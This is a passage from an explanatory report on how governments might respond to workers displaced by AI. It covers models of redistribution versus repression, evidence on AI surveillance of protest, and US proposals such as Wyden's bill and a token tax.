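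|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 15 | Transfers | Repression, unless giving the vote costs under 25 |
| Transfers become much cheaper | 5 | 3 | Transfers | Repression, unless giving the vote costs under 5 |
| Repression becomes much cheaper | 5 | 8 | Repression | Repression |

When T is 3, the elite would rather pay people than fight them, but it uses force because those who expect the payments to stop may revolt anyway. When T is 8, the elite uses force even if everyone trusts its promises, and even though transfers are cheaper than they were before AI.

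Enforcing promises of support therefore matters most when transfers cost the state less than repression. Besides the vote, *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) names constitutional rights to social support as a way to make such promises credible. Most people in today's democracies can already vote, so they are in a stronger position than the labourers of 1830, provided they can keep that right.

L could also fall. If automated forces made a successful revolt so unlikely that L dropped to 2, the elite would neither pay 3 nor spend 5. It could ignore people who had lost their work, as governments mostly ignored the hand spinners.

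### Why growth might favour force

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents the most detailed formal model of the choice between redistribution and repression, combining a model of automation with a model of revolt. It concludes that automation usually leads a state run for capital owners towards repression. In the model, growth does not make transfers cheaper.

In their model, workers who revolt give up their wages for a chance to seize the capital. Each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is, and a revolt succeeds only if enough workers join. The regime's chance of survival is the ratio of labour's share of national income to capital's share, divided by β, which measures how rewarding a successful revolt would be. If β is 3 and labour receives 60 percent of income, the regime's chance of survival is 50 percent. If automation cuts labour's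 share to 40 percent, the chance falls to about 22 percent.

Individual firms ignore this danger when they automate, because each has a tiny effect on it. A state acting for all the owners can slow automation, tax incomes to provide public services, or repress workers. Repression takes a fixed share of output. Transfers become more expensive as automation spreads, because workers have less in wages to lose and more capital to seize. If workers value a dollar of public services as much as three dollars of wages, the owners' preferred tax rate rises from 25 percent when machines do very little of the work to 50 percent when they do all of it.

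So T rises, whereas it fell in the earlier example. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak, the state eventually represses, sometimes after a period of redistribution. The result is the same when firms can also create new tasks for workers. The conclusion would be stronger if AI also made repression cheaper, a possibility the model leaves out.

The conclusion depends heavily on what it takes to satisfy people. In the model's fully automated economy, transfers cost the owners half of their income and still leave some risk of revolt. If repression fails 5 percent of the time, the model's formulas imply that the owners prefer it unless it would use up more than about 47 percent of national output. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that transfers never remove the threat completely. If transferring a tenth of national income did remove it, the owners would choose transfers whenever repression cost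 more than about 5 percent of output.

Past protests give some reason to think that people might settle for less than the model assumes. The Luddites and the Swing rioters mostly wanted their customary work and wages, and their demands did not grow in proportion to the wealth of mill owners or landlords. But people with no prospect of work might compare themselves with the owners, especially if the owners had become vastly richer.

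Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a country that is already democratic, where owners can overthrow the government if taxes become too high. With full automation and the same 5 percent failure rate, owners would prefer a coup once taxes exceeded about 29 percent of income if repression cost 25 percent of output. If AI cut the cost of repression to 5 percent of output, that threshold would fall to about 10 percent. Many rich democracies already collect more than 29 percent of national income in tax. However, the model assumes that owners can act together and that a coup costs them nothing beyond the repression. In practice, owners often disagree, and they would need soldiers or machines that would obey them.

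Voters might also respond by slowing automation. In another model, from *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025), a democracy automates less than an unregulated market would if wealth is more concentrated than labour. A system that gave people votes in proportion to their wealth might automate too much.

### Has AI made repression cheaper so far?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance. The best evidence on whether this surveillance prevents protest comes from China.

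Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, linked reports of local unrest to government purchases of facial-recognition software. Police bought more of it after unrest in their area, so directly comparing places with and without the software would have been misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead studied the effect of weather that tends to encourage protest, and found that it led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the software. Purchases by other government departments made no such difference, which makes it less likely that richer or better-run places were simply calmer.

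Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, so AI seems to replace some of the labour that repression requires. But Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, separates the effect of cameras on protest from that of facial recognition software, using 8.2 million street images and the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with the software had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. They discouraged protest within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, though some protests may have moved a little further away. The paper attributes the difference to police using the software to identify organisers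 and stop them before a protest grows. But the city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy such software may also police protest more effectively in other ways.

Other evidence suggests that repression is still difficult and expensive. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite heavy surveillance. In 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country and turned into open criticism of its leaders. Protest might have risen even faster without surveillance, so this does not show that the technology fails. But China also relies on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police, and it still has to pay them and keep them loyal.

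Carrozza and colleagues worry more about partly democratic countries that never built such a network and can now buy ready-made surveillance systems. At least 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance of cities, including about $470 million in Nigeria and $456 million in Mauritius, according to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*. Established democracies also use the technology against protesters. In India, police scanned crowds at mass youth protests from vans with facial-recognition cameras, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, and activists are challenging the practice in court.

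All of this evidence is about finding and stopping protesters. It doesn't show that a government could defeat a mass revolt without the cooperation of soldiers and police, so nobody knows whether R could fall as far as 5.

### Ownership as a replacement for the strike

People who can no longer bargain by withholding their labour might bargain by withholding something else. One proposal is to give them part of the capital that replaces them. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes Le Grand's plan for universal basic capital, which would give every citizen an equity stake. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses the public investment funds of Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi to show that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into lasting public wealth.

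Such a fund provides income but not necessarily bargaining power. A Norwegian cannot withdraw $300,000 from the national fund or stop it from investing. She can influence it through her vote, but residents of Abu Dhabi, a monarchy, have no comparable vote. Individual shares would give people a stronger legal claim, but a government that no longer feared its citizens could tax the dividends away or cancel the shares. Confiscating shares would be easier than taking back land, which a farmer physically occupies.

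Epoch AI discusses combining universal basic capital with "kill switches" that would let people turn off some of the machines, much as strikers withdraw their labour. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise proposes giving people economic leverage comparable to workers' power to withhold labour.

These switches would have many of the weaknesses of a strike. If 100 million people each controlled an equal share of a country's AI, a million of them acting together could stop only 1 percent of it. They would presumably lose the income from their shares while the machines were idle, so they would need savings or a strike fund. Companies could also move their work to countries without switches. The West Coast dockers avoided this problem because their union covered the whole coast. The switches would also have to work against the wishes of whoever built and guarded the machines.

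Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful, for example with AI tools that help individuals compete with large organisations. Such tools seem unlikely to keep people useful for long if AI can do every job without human help, but they might extend how long people have bargaining power.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes three stages: people use AI as a tool, AI fully automates some essential tasks, and AI automates all of them. Workers would have the most bargaining power in the first two stages, while employers and tax offices still depended on them. The paper therefore urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to share the money, which resembles the dockers' reasoning in 1960.

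## How the historical conditions apply to AI displacement today

Governments in 2026 still need most of their people to work, so the conditions that shaped earlier responses to displacement can still apply. But the political debate has started unusually early. Parliament debated the handloom weavers in 1835, when their trade had already collapsed, whereas members of Congress are mostly arguing about job losses that economists have forecast but not yet measured.

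### Measured losses and forecasts

According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), AI had caused no major displacement of American workers by late October 2026, and most of the job cuts linked to it were in technology companies.

National totals can hide harm to one group. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. A slump in technology hiring after interest rates rose may explain part of this fall. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records and found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Their records end in 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks unsupervised,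 so they offer little evidence about 2026. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites evidence that AI has lowered labour's share of income across European regions, which can happen without anyone losing a job.

The forecasts are much larger. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, or about 10 to 12 million people, and a warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

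AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* lists law, accounting, marketing, finance and software engineering among the professions that AI tools are entering. If employers respond by hiring fewer beginners, many of the people harmed will never have had a job to lose. American unemployment insurance generally pays nothing to people without recent earnings, such as new graduates who can't find a first job.

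### Governments that want AI

The Trump administration has much the same interest in AI that British ministers had in cotton machinery. It champions AI as key to American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reports that Trump and other leaders consider it critical to national security.

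Some politicians who want to tax AI share this goal. Ron Wyden (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed a tax on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In his white paper, he promises that the tax will not endanger American leadership in AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt the building of data centres. Many communities object to the centres' effects on electricity prices, pollution and water supplies. PBS reports that anger over electricity prices helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey.

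The possibility of a moratorium gives supporters of AI a reason to offer compensation, as the threat of tariffs gave Britain's Liberals a reason to offer social reform. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* presents Wyden's tax as an option for Democrats who dislike the moratorium. But many opponents of data centres are worried about their electricity bills, which longer unemployment benefits would not lower.

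Other governments have different interests. AI can do some of the software and office work that India sells to foreign companies, so the Indian government has to weigh AI's benefits against possible damage to a major export industry. Britain and Denmark expect to use AI widely, but American companies own most of the leading systems, so the British and Danish governments could face the job losses without collecting much of the profit.

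### Educated voters and weak unions

Most workers exposed to AI can vote, unlike the hand spinners and most Black cotton pickers. University graduates also vote more often than other Americans. But the workers exposed to AI don't form a single trade. A programmer in Texas and a paralegal in Ohio may both fear AI without supporting the same party or wanting the same policy.

The workers AI may displace also have little union organisation. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports that American union membership has fallen from roughly a third of the workforce in the 1950s to about a tenth. In Britain a little over a fifth of employees belong to unions, but in Denmark about two-thirds do.

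Some unions can still bargain over machines as the West Coast dockers did. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won an agreement barring studios from forcing them to use AI. Studios needed new scripts and had few other ways to get them. Junior accountants have no comparable union, and an employer that expects AI to do their work would lose little if they went on strike.

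Most unions have to rely on political influence instead. The presidents of the Teamsters, a large transport union, and the American Federation of Teachers both support a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, according to his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The bill would tax technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and more help for people who lose their jobs.

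Speed could make both unions and legislatures less effective. In Allen's figures, power looms took more than thirty years to triple their speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Employers adopt new tools much more slowly than that, but adoption can be fast once a machine is good enough, as it was among cotton planters. Sudden job losses would be more visible than gradual ones, and voters might be quicker to see them as nobody's fault. They would also leave less time to set up an assistance programme. Under the American trade law of 1962, officials approved no workers for assistance for seven years.

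### What displaced workers can claim now

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, typically at less than half of a worker's previous pay. Labour experts interviewed for The New York Times' *The Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* said the system was unlikely to cover many of the workers most at risk from AI. Some retraining schemes for earlier groups of displaced workers have lapsed.

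Many people who qualify for unemployment benefits never claim them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* attributes this partly to confusing rules and a complicated application process. Officials can therefore limit spending without a workhouse by making benefits hard to get.

Denmark lets employers dismiss people fairly easily but supports them generously afterwards. Insured workers can draw benefits for up to two years, and the state pays for training and help with job searches. Britain pays people who have made enough contributions a little over £90 a week for up to six months, after which they can get only means-tested aid. Most Indian workers have informal jobs with no unemployment insurance.

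These differences may affect how people regard AI. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace their own jobs. Only 14 percent of Britons thought AI's economic effects would benefit ordinary people. Denmark's safety net could explain why Danes were less afraid, but so could the country's prosperity or its citizens' trust in government.

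### Blame, and the difficulty of proving a cause

Few American politicians blame workers for losing jobs to AI. In an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll, nearly 80 percent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. Support for redistribution is probably weaker than this figure suggests, because the question, as Blake reports it, did not mention taxes. Some respondents may also have wanted limits on AI rather than payments to the unemployed.

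Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that earlier aid programmes did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else, and that expanding them could leave millions idle. This is a milder form of what the Poor Law commissioners believed in 1834. *Resilient by Design* replies that research generally finds such effects to be limited, and that they matter less if AI makes jobs scarce across the whole economy. The mixed evidence on American retraining partly supports Solon and Gramm, but it is not an argument against paying people while they look for work.

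If a benefit is reserved for workers displaced by AI, someone has to decide whether AI caused each dismissal. This can be hard to judge, because a company might cut staff after a bad year and use AI to cover their work, or it might blame AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look modern. American aid for workers displaced by trade depended on a similar judgement, and Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that the aid failed to reach many of the people it was meant for.

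### Six bills about data and training

AI's effects on work were barely on the federal agenda until 2026, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), which attributes the recent flood of proposals to public anxiety and competition for votes. The early bills were cautious. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reviews six that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Their two main aims are to measure AI's effects on jobs and to support training. At least three have sponsors from both parties:

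- **AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act:** certain large companies and federal agencies would regularly report how AI was affecting their workforce, including layoffs and new hires.
- **AI Workforce PREPARE Act:** the government would track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, improve its job forecasts and study a rapid retraining programme.
- **AI Workforce Training Act:** companies could deduct 30 percent of the cost of AI training from their tax bills, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

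The other three are the Workforce of the Future Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act.

GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether small trials and grants could expand quickly enough if job losses came fast. It lists stronger unemployment insurance among the measures that later laws should add. The training credit would not meet that need, because it would pay employers for staff they keep and retrain and give nothing to workers they had dismissed.

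PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) lists the bill of that name as still in committee. The data collection it proposes is a modest response, but it could matter later. British statistics of the 1880s grouped vagrants with the unemployed, which made it harder to see how many people wanted work and could not find it.

### Wyden's bill and the tax on tokens

On 23 October 2026, Wyden released a draft bill that would pay displaced workers directly. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) describes minimum standards for state unemployment benefits and three further changes:

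- **Longer benefits:** people could draw them for longer in a downturn. Blake gives the figure as 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent.
- **A jobseeker's allowance:** this would go to people whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, including gig workers.
- **Transition Wages:** workers displaced by AI would receive income while they retrained.

The increase to 52 weeks is smaller than it looks, because existing law adds 13 or 20 weeks in some states when unemployment is very high. The trigger is also hard to reach, since national unemployment has reached 8.5 percent in only four downturns since 1948. AI could harm many workers without meeting it. If AI displaced 6 percent of workers over several years and most of them took worse-paid jobs, as the Swedish ironworkers did, the unemployment rate might hardly change.

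Transition Wages might help some of these people if they could show that AI had displaced them. Blake reports that the programme would add up to 26 weeks of support, but also cites an account in which income support during training could last up to two years.

The allowance may be the more important change. According to Capitol Releases, Wyden's plan builds on an earlier bill that offered $250 a week to unemployed people not covered by unemployment insurance, including the self-employed and first-time job seekers. If the new bill keeps that rule, it would cover graduates who can't find a first job because of AI.

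The bill's sponsors are all Democrats, whose party had no Senate majority when Wyden released it. Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to get through the Finance Committee without Republican support.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill from the summer of 2026 that would tax the largest AI companies and spend the money on jobs. A token is a small unit of data, often part of a word, that an AI model processes. When unemployment is 5 percent or less, a company would pay the larger of two amounts, either 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies. For example, a hypothetical company with tokens worth $10 billion and revenue of $8 billion would pay $240 million, because 3 percent of its revenue is more than the $200 million it would owe on its tokens. Both rates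 would rise with unemployment.

The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. From 1598, English parishes similarly had to set the able-bodied poor to work, though few people would equate a care job with a workhouse. A displaced accountant might still find the work badly paid or unsuitable.

Both bills would tie help to the unemployment rate, so Congress would not have to vote again during a crisis. That partly answers Acemoglu and Robinson's point that governments make promises under pressure and break them afterwards, but a later Congress could still repeal the rule.

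### Paying for benefits when fewer people earn wages

American employers fund most unemployment insurance through payroll taxes. The federal tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, so an employer pays the same federal tax for a lawyer as for a full-time cleaner. State taxes vary, but if AI reduced the number of employees, revenue would fall as claims rose.

The tax system may also encourage employers to replace workers. Osmonbekov reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots partly for this reason. An American employer who pays someone $60,000 also owes about $4,600 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, while spending $60,000 on AI services incurs no equivalent tax.

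*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that inequality would grow as income moved from workers to owners. In the United States, wealth is distributed less equally than income. On a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything, income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75, and ownership of company shares above 0.9. In the most automated economy the paper considers, nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. Only policies that shared out this capital or the income from it would then reduce inequality for long.

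By that reasoning, Wyden's tax on data centres has better long-term prospects than a tax on wages. His package would also end several tax breaks, including one that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. Operators might respond by building abroad, though the white paper forecasts that construction will continue for years.

Sanders would go much further, with a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in the companies. Britain and India could not easily copy this, because the companies' owners and most of their assets are elsewhere. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that if a country's people own no AI, inequality at home is the same whether the income goes to foreigners or to an AI system that controls its own earnings.

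### Transition insurance and union-run insurance

Several American researchers, including Litan in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, want insurance designed for job losses from AI. *Resilient by Design* proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone's new job pays less than the old one. An income guarantee would take over if joblessness became widespread and lasting. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also includes wage insurance, along with a national minimum for unemployment benefits.

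Wage insurance would reach people who, like the Swedish ironworkers, never appear in unemployment figures because they found worse jobs.

Hertel-Fernandez would instead let unions and similar organisations run unemployment insurance. A worker could choose a union fund over the state one, and the fund would pay benefits, offer training and help with the search for work. Wyden's Transition Wages are the clearest comparison:

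| Scheme | Who would pay | Who would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Transition Wages | Data centre operators, at least in part | Workers displaced by AI, while they retrain |
| Union-run funds | Employers and workers, through payroll contributions, with federal subsidies | Unemployed workers who choose a union fund, whatever cost them their jobs |

The union funds would avoid arguments over whether AI caused a dismissal, but they would rely on payrolls that AI might shrink. Transition Wages would not rely on those payrolls, but they would be open to arguments about the cause of a dismissal.

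The union plan is also meant to rebuild organisation by giving workers a reason to deal with unions. Denmark's similar funds, most of them linked to unions, probably help explain its high union membership. But members gain bargaining power only if employers still need their labour. Employers may object more to unions controlling the benefits than to the cost, much as southern planters accepted federal money that local landowners distributed. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, reports that at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides.

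### Conditions, penalties and surveillance

The best-known American proposals on AI job losses would provide data, training, benefits or jobs. Displaced workers would also be subject to older, harsher rules, which legislators and judges made for other reasons.

Congress tightened some of these rules in a 2025 law. Many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, will have to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month from 2027. The same law extended existing work requirements for food aid to people aged 55 to 64. These requirements limit most adults without young children to three months of food aid in three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. A 60-year-old bookkeeper who lost her job to AI and could not find another might lose her food aid after three months.

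Denmark and Britain require unemployed people to search for jobs and can cut their benefits if they don't. This requirement resembles the workhouse test more than the vagrancy laws, and like that test it assumes that people who want work can find some. Such rules cause less harm when jobs are plentiful, but a government that kept them through a large loss of work would be penalising people for a shortage they did not create.

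People who lose their homes can face criminal penalties. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that cities may punish people for sleeping outside even if they have nowhere else to go. The British government, by contrast, announced in 2025 that it would repeal the Vagrancy Act of 1824.

Existing laws could also be used against people who protest over AI. Since 2017, more than a dozen American states have increased the penalties for trespassing on or damaging "critical infrastructure", mostly after protests against oil pipelines. Protesters who trespass on or damage a data centre could face the same penalties in states that count it as critical infrastructure.

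Employers already use AI to watch for organised opposition. Steffens told a House committee about an Amazon system that combines data on supposed threats to the business, including union drives at its Whole Foods shops and the presence of local union branches. Surveillance by a company does not count as state repression, but it could weaken the organisation through which workers have won compensation.

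### Why people hurt by technology may not vote for transfers

Workers exposed to AI have the vote, but they may not use it to demand redistribution. The earlier studies Jacobs reviews found that workers exposed to automation often turned to right-wing populist parties that did not favour wider transfers. Generous welfare did not seem to prevent this.

Jacobs's explanation is that a job provides more than money. In his model, the payment that would fully compensate someone for leaving work is

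T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is the person's pay, N_W is the value of the purpose, company and status that work provides, N_NW is the value of the same things outside work, and α is how much the person values extra money. Suppose someone earns £30,000 and would need another £3,000 to make up for losing her colleagues and sense of purpose. A benefit that replaced all her pay would still leave her £3,000 short. She might then prefer a party that promised to restore her old job or standing to one that offered a larger benefit.

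The survey gives some support to the first part of this argument. Jacobs classified workers by what they valued most about their jobs. A third chose purpose, learning or contributing to society, and about a quarter chose pay and benefits. One in five workers said they would not quit even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. The share was 23 percent among those who valued purpose most and 14 percent among those who valued pay most.

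But three-quarters of workers would give up their jobs in return for their full salary or less, presumably because they also value free time, which the model leaves out. Actual unemployment benefits are far below full salary and soon run out, so lost income would probably still be the larger problem for most displaced workers.

Jacobs found no statistically clear link in any group between expecting to lose one's own job to AI and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, so the results do not confirm that threatened workers turn to populists. In Britain, the only country where the survey covered redistribution, workers who mainly valued the community at work favoured it somewhat more if they expected to lose their jobs to AI. This is closer to what the simple theory of self-interest predicts.

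Many workers who thought AI would replace them were still optimistic about it. Among those who valued purpose, 44 percent expected AI to improve the availability of work in their industry. People who expected AI to harm their whole industry viewed it much more negatively, and in Britain they were also more likely to think the political system was rigged. As Jacobs had predicted, people who valued work for more than its pay reacted most strongly against AI's political effects.

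Most of the respondents still have jobs, and the survey cannot show whether fear of AI changes political views or the reverse. The Indian sample was also unusually urban and educated. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the research and employs Jacobs.

Earlier research on automation and populism mostly covered factory and routine office workers, and graduates may react differently. In Jacobs's survey, graduates' odds of intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party were about 40 percent lower than those of similar people without degrees.
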